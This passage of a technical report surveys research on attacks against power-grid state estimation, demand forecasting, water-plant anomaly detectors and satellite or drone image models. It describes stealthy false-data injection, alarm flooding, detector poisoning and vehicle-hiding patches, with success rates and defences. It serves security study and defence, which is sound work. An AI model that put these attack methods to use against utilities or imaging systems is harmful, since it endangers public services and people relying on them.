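exactly what it was before the attack. In the example, $H$ is a column of two ones, so $c = 3$ means adding 3 to each meter. Engineers already had methods for finding several bad readings that agree with one another, but those methods start with the same residual test, so an attack that passes it never triggers them.

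The attacker may not need many meters. On a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually set one chosen angle to a false value by changing 10 meters. About this many are expected, because the angle at a bus affects only the flows on its own lines and the power balance at that bus and its neighbours. For a bus with three lines, each metered at both ends, that makes six flow readings and four balance readings.

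The 10 meters have to be the right ones, though. Each meter the attacker does not control adds a condition that $c$ must satisfy, and there are only 299 angles to adjust. An attacker with an arbitrary set of meters is therefore certain to find a hidden attack only if the set contains more than 800. Operators can also use these conditions to block attacks by protecting well-chosen meters. In the two-meter example, protecting either one is enough.

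### Attacks without a map of the grid

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to obtain. This requirement looks even harder to meet with the more accurate "AC" model, which is nonlinear and includes the size of each voltage. The attacker then has to add $h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$ to the readings, where $h$ calculates the readings from the voltages. This requires knowing the grid's current state as well as its layout.

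But an attacker may be able to learn enough from old readings. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) explains this geometrically. The combinations of readings that physics permits form a surface within the larger space of combinations that meters could report. The residual measures how far a set of readings is from that surface. In the two-meter example, the surface is the line on which both readings are equal. False readings pass the test if they are close enough to the surface, no matter how the attacker found them.

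Xiao and Weng looked for such readings by using the fact that the power equations have the same form on every grid. Each reading is a weighted sum of terms such as $V_iV_k\cos(\theta_i - \theta_k)$, where $V_i$ and $\theta_i$ are the size and angle of the voltage at bus $i$, and only the weights depend on the particular lines. They built this form into a neural network and trained it on up to 1,440 past sets of readings. They tested it on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, using real demand patterns from Pittsburgh. In the main tests, the attacker could change every reading.

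With the threshold set to pass 95% of genuine readings, the false ones passed 95.1% of the time, so the operator could not tell from an alarm whether an attack was under way. Xiao and Weng also tried a learned detector that compresses the readings, reconstructs them, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. The false readings passed it 96.9% of the time. It checks for much the same consistency as the residual does, so it has the same weakness. Tripling the size of the attack lowered the two pass rates only to 92.4% and 94.6%.

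Forged readings may still be recognizable because they contain too little noise. Genuine readings always disagree a little, and a neural network trained to produce typical readings can smooth these disagreements away. If both meters in the example showed exactly 13 every time, the residual would be zero, which passes the usual test but would look very odd after a few hundred readings. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) concerns this missing noise, and notes that defences aimed specifically at learned attacks have received little attention.

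### Detectors trained on past readings

The residual test checks one set of readings at a time, and only for consistency. A false state can be consistent but unlikely, such as one that shows an office district drawing full power at three on a Sunday morning. A detector trained on past data can learn which states are unusual, as anomaly detectors in water plants do.

Cost is another reason for the interest in learned detectors. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) notes that earlier proposals relied on encrypted, tamper-proof equipment or independent sensors at selected points, which are expensive to install. A learned detector needs only computing power and data. But real examples of attacks are scarce, so researchers usually simulate them, label each set of readings as normal or attacked, and train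 a neural network to tell the two apart.

An attacker now has to pass both checks. They start with a hidden attack $Hc$ and add a further change that makes the detector classify the readings as normal. In the toy alarm at the start of this report, the attacker could move each of 1,000 inputs in whichever direction helped. Here most such changes would raise the residual. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only further changes of the form $H\delta$, which correspond to a change $\delta$ in the angles. On a 118-bus grid this leaves the attacker at most 117 quantities to adjust instead of 490 separate readings. The attacker then searches for the $\delta$ that minimizes

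$$\lVert \delta \rVert + \lambda\, g(z + Hc + H\delta),$$

where $g$ is positive while the detector's output favours "attacked" and zero once it favours "normal". The first term keeps the change small, so that the original attack still has roughly its intended effect, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

### Changing the detector, and the grid

Chen and colleagues tested this attack on simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. Their attacker could falsify up to half of the state variables and had white-box access to the detector. The researchers first tried four standard defences that stay fixed after training, including two kinds of adversarial training. The defended detectors correctly classified about 90 to 99% of normal readings and ordinary hidden attacks, but caught none of the attacks designed to evade the detector.

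Their own defence replaces the single detector with ten slightly different ones that vote, and the operator periodically trains a new set. When six of the ten were adversarially trained, the set caught 94.2% of the evasive attacks on the 14-bus grid. Building the set took about an hour.

They then changed the grid itself. Some lines have devices that adjust their reactance, which affects how much power flows for a given difference in angle. Adjusting the reactance changes $H$, so readings forged with the old matrix no longer fit. In the two-meter example, suppose the operator secretly rescales the second meter to show twice the quantity. Genuine readings might now be 10.1 and 19.9, with a residual of 0.13. An attacker who still adds 3 to both raises the residual to 1.48.

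Small adjustments to the lines caught fewer than 10% of the evasive attacks when used alone. Large adjustments caught over 99%, but raised the cost of generation by 1.6% because the grid no longer ran at its cheapest setting. Combining a small adjustment with ten voting detectors, only one of them adversarially trained, also caught over 99% and raised the cost by 0.1%.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the attacker knew the current detector when facing the fixed defences, but only the original detector and the old line settings when facing the changing ones. Much of the improvement may therefore come from secrecy, and an attacker who learned of each change could perhaps do as well as before. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that changing the line settings every few hours is fast enough to stay ahead of someone who has to infer them from readings. It would not help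 much against an intruder who can look up the new settings in the control room's files.

### An attacker with only a few sensors

In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), Islam, Kurban and colleagues studied an attacker who knows neither the grid nor the detector. They simulated the 300-bus grid using hourly demand patterns for the year up to July 2026 from PJM, a large US grid operator. They put sensors at only 87 buses to make the setting more realistic. The attacker controls 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of these sites and can read only their past and present measurements.

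The attacker uses this history to fit two approximate linear relations. One links active power, which does useful work, to voltage angles. The other links reactive power, which affects voltage levels, to voltage magnitudes. The attacker then trains two neural networks against each other. One produces false readings, with a penalty for departing from the fitted relations, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones.

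Islam and colleagues compared the new attack with seven others, using ten detectors that they had trained on examples of all eight. The new attack went undetected 84.28% of the time, averaged over the detectors and the four levels of access, compared with 57.08% for the next best attack. It also passed the chi-squared residual test 83.45% of the time. When the attacker controlled only nine sites, the attack still evaded the learned detectors 82.35% of the time on average.

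Detectors did much better when they also received a measure of how well the readings satisfied the AC equations. One older attack evaded an ordinary detector 90% of the time, but only 12% when the detector had this measure. The new attack still evaded the best of the improved detectors 73.8% of the time.

Even at an evasion rate of 84%, the detectors did better than chance. The researchers allowed each detector about 5% false alarms, and random alarms at that rate would miss 95% of attacks. On average, the detectors flagged 15.7% of attacked hours and 5.4% of hours without an attack, which is about 3.8 alarms a day instead of 1.3. An operator could conclude little from a single alarm but should be able to notice an increase that lasted several days, so a long attack would be harder to hide than the hourly figure suggests.

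The damage is also hard to judge. Overestimates and underestimates of demand at individual buses added up to 22.31% of the total load, or about 4.11 GW, but they mostly cancelled out, so the estimate of total demand was off by only about 30 MW on average. The control room would have nearly the right total but the wrong demand at individual buses, which could hide an overloaded line or suggest an overload where there is none. Islam and colleagues did not simulate how operators would respond, so the study does not show whether anyone would lose power.

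### Changing the temperature to change the forecast

Operators also forecast demand, usually a day ahead, to decide which power stations to start. Temperature is an important input and often comes from an outside weather service. An attacker can change the temperatures on their way to the demand model, and so does not have to corrupt the weather forecast at its source, as in the satellite attack.

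Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, altered the temperature inputs of three neural networks that forecast electricity demand in Switzerland. Their black-box attacker knows only the type of model, and finds temperatures that distort the forecasts by using a substitute trained on historical data or by querying the real model.

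The models' average error on unaltered data was 1.5–1.7%. When the attacker could change temperatures by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), it rose to 9.0–12.7% with the substitute model and 11.7–13.1% with queries. Even a 1 °F change sometimes moved the forecast by more than 500 MW, in a system where demand was normally 6,500–9,500 MW. The substitute had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers trained it on the same data as the real model. They note that training it on less or different data could weaken the attack.

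They then used the false forecasts to run a simplified power system with seven generators and a small reserve. When the attacker lowered the forecast, the system started too few generators. Over ten weeks, it had to cut off some customers on 27% of days with the substitute attack and 31% with the query attack. On 86 to 90% of days, the running generators could not change their output as fast as demand changed. Raising the forecast mainly wasted money. On some days it added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

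The share of days with cut-offs is not a realistic estimate of blackout risk. The simulation fixes the choice of generators a day ahead and cuts off customers as soon as those generators fall short. In reality, Swiss operators can revise the forecast during the day, start fast generators or import power from several neighbouring countries.

A false forecast could do more harm when operators have less room to correct for it. After an outage, they reconnect customers in stages and need to know how much power each group will draw. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines attacks on these forecasts, again through weather data, and warns that they could undermine the restoration plan and the grid's stability. It adds that utilities increasingly run forecasting models on cloud platforms, where an attacker may be able to query them without entering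 the utility's network.

### Learned controllers and calculators

Some researchers want models to control parts of the grid directly. They train these controllers by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in a simulated grid with a score for good results. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) considers controllers that keep voltages within limits. In its threat model, the attacker shows the controller a false state of the grid that is close to the true one. The controller chooses an action that suits the false state, but the grid responds according to the true one. The paper describes existing controllers of this kind as highly vulnerable and proposes training them on altered states.

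Other tests use an opponent that damages the grid instead of falsifying data. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), the opponent disconnects lines on a simulated grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. It can attack once every 50 steps and can target only about a sixth of the lines. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes results for learned controllers that reroute power on a 14-bus grid with an opponent. None of the twelve listed versions of one controller completed a test run, and on average they survived less than 5% of the steps.

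That score is very poor, but learning may not be to blame, since a grid this small may fail under any controller when an opponent attacks it. Finding out would require running a conventional controller against the same opponent.

Learned models can also replace slow calculations. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for inputs that cause large errors in a network that predicts voltages and power flows on a 14-bus grid. The worst voltage error was 0.08 per unit, or 8% of the reference value, while operators commonly try to keep voltages within about 5% of it. Changing one bus's voltage in a training example by 0.04 per unit could be enough to cause an error that met Parker's criteria for failure. These errors don't require an attacker, since a grid could drift by itself into an operating point where the model fails. A proposed solution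 is much easier to check than to find, so the operator can put the predicted voltages back into the power equations and run the conventional calculation if the equations do not balance.

### What operators use, and what an attacker needs

Xiao and Weng, who are academics, describe the chi-squared residual test as the most widely deployed check of its kind, but their paper is not a survey of operators. The learned detectors and controllers described above all ran on simulated grids, so the results are weak evidence of how exposed today's control rooms are. But Chen, Tan and Zhang wrote in 2019 that neural networks were already well established in demand forecasting, and that companies sold forecasting as a service. Forecasting models are therefore the learned component that operators are most likely to rely on already, and they take much of their input from outside.

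The attacks presume very different kinds of access:

| Study | What the attacker must change | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Often about 10 well-chosen meters on a 300-bus grid | Grid layout and line properties |
| Xiao and Weng | All readings, in the main tests | Past readings and the general form of the power equations |
| Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor | Meters affected by up to half of the state variables | Grid model and all the detector's parameters |
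| Islam and colleagues | 9 to 87 sensor sites | Past and present readings from those sites |
| Chen, Tan and Zhang | Temperatures sent to the demand model | Type of model, plus similar historical data or the ability to query it |

To falsify meter readings, an attacker must get into substation equipment or the links that carry its data to the control room. Someone with that access might also be able to open breakers directly, in which case the main advantage of false data is that operators may not notice it. Knowledge of the grid's layout is becoming easier to obtain. Xiao and Weng point out that outside analytics companies increasingly process grid measurements, and that the data could leak in transit or storage. Keeping the layout secret therefore offers less protection than it did in 2009, and operators have more reason to control who can alter the readings.

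The temperature attack requires no access to the grid's own network, but it is easier to guard against. An operator can compare temperatures from two suppliers and run a simple demand model alongside the neural network to catch a forecast that moves by 1,000 MW when the temperature has barely changed.

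## Water treatment: hiding from a learned alarm

A water plant's readings depend on one another much as a grid's do, but writing accurate equations for all its pumps, valves, filters and tanks takes a lot of engineering. Researchers have instead trained neural networks on past data to recognize how the readings normally move together and raise an alarm when that pattern breaks. An attacker who is already tampering with the plant must also falsify readings to avoid triggering the alarm, as in a false-data attack on a grid.

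### How the alarm works

The usual design is a reconstruction-based anomaly detector. It often uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Many autoencoders pass the sensor readings through a layer with fewer values than there are sensors, so they can't simply copy the readings and have to learn how they are related.

Suppose two flow meters sit on the same pipe, and the network can pass on only one number. It learns to pass on the average and output it twice. For normal readings of 10.1 and 9.9, it returns 10 and 10, so each value is off by only 0.1. If someone opens a drain between them, the meters may read 10 and 6. The network then returns 8 and 8, and each value is off by 2.

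With $n$ sensors, the detector computes the average squared error

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2,$$

where $r_i$ is a reading and $v_i$ is the network's reproduction of it. The error is 0.01 for the normal readings and 4 with the drain open. The alarm sounds when $\varepsilon$, averaged over a short window of time, exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set this threshold from normal data alone, for example at the level that 99.5% of the training errors stay below. This is a large practical advantage, because recordings of attacks on real plants are scarce.

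### The test plants

Much of the research uses three datasets. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that purifies water in six stages. Its dataset records 51 sensors and actuators every second for 11 days, with 36 attacks in the last four days. Water Distribution (WADI), at the same university, has reservoirs, consumer tanks and pumps run by three controllers. Its dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks. BATADAL, from a competition held in 2016 and 2017, simulates a town's water network. It has 43 variables and covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks.

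### Concealing an attack

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who sits between the plant's controllers and its supervisory system. The controllers still receive true readings, but the detector sees whatever the attacker sends. They compared three ways of choosing the false readings:

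- In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day.
- The white-box attacker can run the detector privately. They find the sensor with the largest error, try other values from its normal range, keep the best one, and repeat until the total error falls below the threshold.
- The black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general kind. They record normal traffic and train an autoencoder of their own on it. During the attack, this network turns the abnormal readings into similar ones that fit the normal pattern.

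The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attacked moments it flags. Without concealment, recall was 0.68 on WADI and 0.60 on BATADAL.

| Readings the attacker can falsify | Replay | White-box | Black-box, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI: all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI: 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI: 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI: those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
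| BATADAL: all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL: 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL: 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL: those of one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

An attacker who controls every reading can hide an attack without machine learning by replaying a complete old recording, because the recorded readings match each other. Replaying only some of the readings can make the attack easier to detect, because yesterday's flow does not match today's tank level. On the BATADAL dataset, replaying 25 of the 43 readings made the attack much easier to detect than leaving them unchanged. The learned method avoids this problem by adjusting the current readings instead of replacing them with old ones.

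Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls fewer than 95% of the readings. That describes BATADAL well, but on WADI, replaying just four readings lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.44. And on BATADAL, an attacker with one controller did almost as well with replay as with the learned method. Which readings the attacker controls seems to matter as much as how many. The rows with 4, 25 or 30 readings favour the attacker, since the researchers picked the readings their attacks had changed most often. The one-controller rows are closer to what an intruder might actually control.

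The black-box attacker doesn't need much data either. On BATADAL, an attacker who trained on a random 5% of the year's normal readings and could falsify everything still cut recall to 0.22. Attacks not designed for any particular detector also worked on two other kinds of neural network, cutting recall from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18.

Recall here is the share of moments during attacks that the detector flags, so a recall of 0.12 does not mean that 88% of attacks go unnoticed. If a detector flags seven minutes of an hour-long attack, an operator may well investigate. The team's live test on the WADI plant is more informative because it counted whole attacks. The detector caught four of the team's five manipulations of the plant, but none when the team repeated them with false readings for all the sensors. The learned method needed about 5 milliseconds for each set of readings, well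 within the plant's 10-second reporting interval.

### Cruder forgeries

Much simpler attacks can defeat some detectors. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four detectors that do not use deep learning. They defeated three of them by replacing each reading with its usual average and holding it constant. Recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06 for the first detector, from 0.47 to 0.0005 for the second and from 0.28 to 0 for the third. The second detector checks for violations of rules such as "when this pump starts, that flow rises". When every reading is constant, no pump appears to start, so the detector has no rule to check. A person watching the readings would immediately notice that they had stopped changing.

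The fourth detector still caught every attack when the readings were frozen. It compares three sensors with one another and with their own values 100 time steps earlier. When the researchers removed either comparison, the detector missed every attack hidden by a constant value. Replaying earlier readings from all three sensors also defeated the full detector, but replaying two lowered recall only to 0.77. The test was small, with three sensors in a simulated plant, but it suggests that a detector should compare readings both across sensors and over time.

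A more sophisticated attack may be easier to detect than frozen readings. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks*, a 2025 simulation study of water treatment, the attacker uses an approximate model of the plant to subtract the effects of the attack from the sensor readings. PASAD, one of the three detectors that frozen readings had fooled, raised an alarm soon after this attack began, possibly because errors in the attacker's model left traces that frozen readings do not.

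### Do the detectors work without an opponent?

The high scores that researchers report for these detectors can be misleading. Many studies use a rule called point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose an alarm goes off at random in 1% of seconds. During a ten-minute attack, it has a 99.8% chance ($1 - 0.99^{600}$) of going off at least once and getting credit for all 600 seconds. Detectors are often compared by F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged moments that are genuine, and 1 is perfect. If attacks make up 12% of the data, as in one common version of SWaT, this useless alarm has an F1 score of about 0.96 with point adjustment and about 0.02 without it.

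*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites a demonstration that random scores beat every leading model on SWaT and WADI under point adjustment. *DARTs* (2025), which presents a new detector, still used point adjustment for all its results. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the measures proposed to replace it and found that a random detector could not get a misleadingly high score on them in a single run. But some of the measures become unreliable if researchers make many attempts and report only the best.

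The attacks in the datasets are another weakness. According to *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, most anomalies in SWaT and WADI are visible in individual sensors, so a simple model that ignores the relations between sensors does as well as a complicated one. These datasets therefore barely test whether a detector can use those relations, which it must do to catch a concealment attack. They also contain few attacks. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) compares SWaT's 36 hand-made attacks with the 117,960 that its method generated automatically.

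*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely set each detector to a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1% and added nine kinds of disturbance to the real plant's normal records. For seven of the nine, the best of four classical statistical methods flagged all or nearly all of the disturbed moments. The better of two neural networks never flagged more than 12%, although it had done well on several of the simulated disturbances. These results may not carry over to a waterworks, and the training data included the test period, which may affect some methods more than others. Still, a utility should not assume that a neural network will outperform older methods on its own plant.

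Ten of the 11 detectors missed Blakely's replayed readings, and the eleventh produced too few distinct scores to be judged at such a low false-alarm rate. This result overstates the detectors' weakness, because he altered records of normal operation, so there was no real attack to show up in the other sensors' readings. The facility also ran steadily nearly all the time, so old readings looked much like new ones.

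### Alarm flooding

An attacker can also do the opposite and set off false alarms until the operators ignore them. Even without an attacker, false alarms are a serious problem for a detector that checks often. One check a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day. If the plant is attacked once a year, its operators will see more than 31,000 false alarms for each real alarm. Blakely's detectors mostly checked every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, which would produce about three false alarms a day at a rate of 0.1% and 29 at 1%.

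False detections often come in runs, but this arithmetic counts each one as a separate alarm. In the live WADI test, Erba and colleagues first ran the detector for seven hours with no attack. It raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. At that rate, operators would get about seven false alarms a day, lasting more than an hour in total.

Flooding operators with false alarms should be much easier than concealing an attack. To hide, the attacker must make the false readings consistent with all the data the detector monitors, whereas almost any clumsy change will trigger an alarm. The failed replays on BATADAL triggered the alarm even though the attacker was trying to avoid it. Falsifying one sensor may be enough if its error is large compared with the threshold.

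None of these studies measured how operators respond to a flood of alarms. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 86 a day take about seven hours. An attacker who triggers another every ten minutes adds 144 alarms and 12 hours of work a day. The operators may then raise the alarm threshold, which makes a real attack easier to hide, or mute the sensors that keep triggering alarms, which may be the ones the attacker controls.

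The attacker also risks detection, because a sudden rise in alarms is a sign that something is wrong. Operators who group alarms by sensor could see that most come from one tank and send someone to read its gauge. This works less well at a plant that already has 86 false alarms a day, where operators could blame a slow increase on an ageing sensor.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Operators may also respond to false alarms by retraining the detector on recent data, as many do anyway to keep up with wear and drift. An earlier study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed found that a detector trained on the older data could become useless. But retraining gives an attacker a chance to poison the detector.

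Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who controls a single sensor. The controller and the detector both receive the sensor's false readings, so the attacker can make a tank overflow by reporting that it is nearly empty. The detector would normally catch this. The plant retrains it only on readings that did not raise an alarm, so the attacker has to change the false readings gradually.

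Suppose the detector's expected level is 0.5 and it accepts any reading within 0.2 of that. The attacker reports 0.35, and no alarm sounds. The false reading enters the training data, and retraining moves the expected level closer to 0.35. The attacker can now report 0.2, and can repeat the process until the detector accepts the reading needed for the real attack.

The researchers simulated seven of SWaT's attacks in this way, with full knowledge of the detector. When the detector used only two consecutive readings at a time, all seven attacks succeeded after one to 11 poisoned samples, each a stretch of false data. When it used 10 to 30 readings, six still succeeded, but one of them took up to 39 samples. In separate tests on artificial signals, large changes often required several times as much poisoned data as original training data. Supplying that much data would take a long time at a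 real plant, where operators might notice or normal changes might undo the poisoning. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind of detector, had also found it harder to poison than models for images or malware.

Kravchik and colleagues also tested defences. Using longer sequences of readings lowered the detector's F1 score by only 2 to 4%. Running two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long, raised the number of poisoned samples needed for one attack on the artificial signals from 8 or fewer to 62. Lowering the threshold also helped, and on SWaT they could reduce it to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms. But a lower threshold makes it easier for an attacker to cause false alarms deliberately.

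Poisoned data can also enter through the plant's archive, for instance if someone labels a recording of an attack as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added such recordings to the training data of 11 detectors on SWaT. The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder that reads sequences, fell from an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.44 when the added data equaled 1% of the normal data. Principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even at 10%.

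The added recordings came from the same set of attacks that the researchers used for testing. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an attacker who plants a copy of the attack they intend to carry out, but a poor guide to the effects of accidentally mislabelling unrelated events. The researchers also set each threshold using clean validation data, which a plant with a corrupted archive might not have.

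Operators can also check new training data against physical rules. For example, the change in a tank's volume should equal what flowed in minus what flowed out. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) applied such rules to detectors that several water plants train together. The rules reduced the effect of poisoned data but did not eliminate it. On WADI, they covered only 3 of 14 attacks, because some water goes to consumers unmetered, so the flows cannot be balanced. Adding a few flow meters at such a plant might improve security more than using a better neural network.

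## Satellite and drone images: damage maps and military targets

Disaster agencies use machine-learning models to identify damaged buildings in satellite and drone images, and armed forces use them to find vehicles, aircraft and installations. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017, uses such models to pick out objects in drone footage. An attacker can change what the cameras record without breaking into a network, by painting, covering or moving things in their view.

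Damage mapping and military target detection overlap more than their aims suggest. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) presented what is now the standard dataset for damage models as a contribution to humanitarian work, but two of its authors worked for the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces.

A few errors usually help an attacker less in damage mapping than in military targeting. Relief agencies mostly choose between districts with thousands of buildings, so a few wrong damage grades hardly affect the overall plan, though they can matter a great deal to the people in those buildings. A commander may be looking for a single missile launcher, so hiding it may be all the attacker needs.

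### From images to a damage map

xBD pairs satellite images from before and after 19 disasters, including earthquakes, floods, wildfires and storms. The events date from 2011 to 2019, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The dataset outlines 850,736 buildings over 45,362 km² and gives each a grade from 0 to 3. Grade 0 means no damage, grade 1 covers minor damage such as missing pieces of roof, grade 2 covers the partial collapse of a wall or roof, and grade 3 means destroyed. Water counts too, so a building surrounded by floodwater gets grade 2 even if its walls look sound.

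Many damage models estimate the probability of each damage grade at every pixel. The software then averages these estimates over the building's outline and picks the most likely grade. At half a metre per pixel, a 10-by-10-metre house covers 400 pixels, so an attacker usually has to change the model's output over much of the house.

Humanitarian agencies use damage assessments to decide where to send aid in the first hours and days (Melamed et al., 2022, *xFBD*). After a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in March 2023, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab worked with the American Red Cross and trained a model for that event alone. *HASTE* (2026), which describes the lab's system, reports that the model had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.80 when checked on the ground, and that each scene took less than two hours. At those rates, for every 1,000 damaged buildings, the map would mark 800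 as damaged, along with about 130 intact ones.

The lab has since mapped damage from Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica and the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela. It publishes its damage data on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, an open website. Clouds seriously limit this mapping. In Jamaica, they hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in the images of Black River and 17,000 of the 61,000 in the images of Montego Bay.

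Drones can fly below the clouds, but they collect more images than experts at the scene can examine. Manzini and Perali (2025) report in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* that drone teams at recent US disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day. Their model, trained on 21,716 damage labels, was the first of its kind to be used operationally at federally declared disasters, during Hurricanes Debby and Helene.

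Ordinary errors are so large that an attacker who wanted to move aid from one district to another would have to change the damage grades of hundreds of buildings. Physically altering that many roofs would be slow and conspicuous, so falsifying the images, the model or the finished map would be more practical. Because relief organizations share these maps openly, someone could also circulate an altered copy without attacking a model.

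### Judging a building by its neighbours

Disasters usually damage whole streets, so a damage model can score well by using a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. This weakness could make falsified images easier to produce. Melamed and colleagues inserted single damaged buildings into images of an undamaged scene and found that the five best entries in xView2, the competition based on xBD, were "surprisingly blind" to them.

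Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, examined nine models of different designs. They moved real buildings into new neighbourhoods and left the buildings' own pixels unchanged. In disasters other than floods, the models classified 73 to 87% of intact buildings as damaged when they were moved into a damaged neighbourhood. In unaltered images, the models also missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones.

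Only 3.6% of the buildings in xBD's test set clearly differ from their neighbours, so such buildings barely affect benchmark scores. They can be much more common in a real disaster. In xBD's non-flood events, about 10% of damaged buildings stood in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of Islahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

Guo and colleagues' result suggests an easy attack, although they were not studying attacks. Someone who can edit the image could surround an intact block with rubble copied from elsewhere, and many models would mark the block as damaged. The attacker would not need gradients or any knowledge of the model. It is less clear whether real rubble dumped around a house would have the same effect, because none of these studies tested it.

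Retraining did not fix the problem. One model trained on artificial scenes with a single damaged building later found 88% of such buildings in similar scenes, but it did no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. It had apparently learned to recognize the artificial scenes. Similarly, when a defender trains a model on examples of an attack, a high score against those examples doesn't show that the weakness has gone.

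Guo and colleagues instead combined each existing model with two small ones. One receives only the image of the building, and the other was trained on images with swapped surroundings, so that it learned not to rely on them. This reduced the number of intact buildings misclassified as damaged because of their damaged surroundings by 40 to 69%. The method was meant to improve accuracy, and an attacker who knew about the extra models could try to fool them as well.

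### Altering the image file

Digital attacks change the image after the camera has recorded it. Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, attacked a model that decides whether a satellite image of part of Rio de Janeiro contains any buildings. Each image covered 200 by 200 metres, and the model classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly. The researchers had white-box access and reported results for 30 images, 20 of them with buildings.

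Without an attack, the model recognized 19 of the 20 images with buildings and wrongly reported buildings in two of the 10 images without them. An attack that takes many small steps, at its strongest setting, reduced the number of buildings images recognized from 19 to three. Under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, the model recognized all 20 but also reported buildings in eight of the 10 images without them. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model, succeeded every time with changes that were very hard to see, but it took almost four minutes per image.

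*Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) shows that digital changes to overhead images can both hide settlements and invent them, and that an attacker may not need the target model's parameters. The researchers altered ten images of Vaihingen in Germany and Zurich in Switzerland to fool one land-cover model, then tested them on other models. One of these, SegNet, labelled most Vaihingen pixels as low vegetation and most Zurich pixels as buildings, though a person would see little difference between the altered images and the originals. Ten images are too few for a reliable success rate.

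These attacks targeted models that identify buildings and land cover, not models that grade damage. A damage model also receives two images, one from before the disaster and one from after, and an attacker could alter either. The attacker would have only a few hours to compute changes to the later image. The earlier image may sit in an archive for years, which would give the attacker much more time to tamper with it. But the attacker could not know exactly what the later image would look like, so the change would have to work for many possible versions of it.

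A model trained during the response, like the one for Rolling Fork, is harder to attack in this way because its parameters don't exist beforehand either. The attacker would have to develop the changes on a substitute model and hope that they also worked on the real one.

### Patches on real cars

An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle from a drone usually can't edit the drone's images, but can put something on or near the vehicle. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed patterns meant to make a car detector miss a car, printed them and filmed the result from above.

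The detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv3, proposes many boxes in an image and gives each an objectness score between 0 and 1, which expresses its confidence that the box contains a car. It reports boxes that score at least 0.5. To hide a car, the attacker has to bring down the score of every box around it, so Du and colleagues searched for the pattern $P$ that minimizes

$$L(P) = \max_k s_k(P) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P).$$

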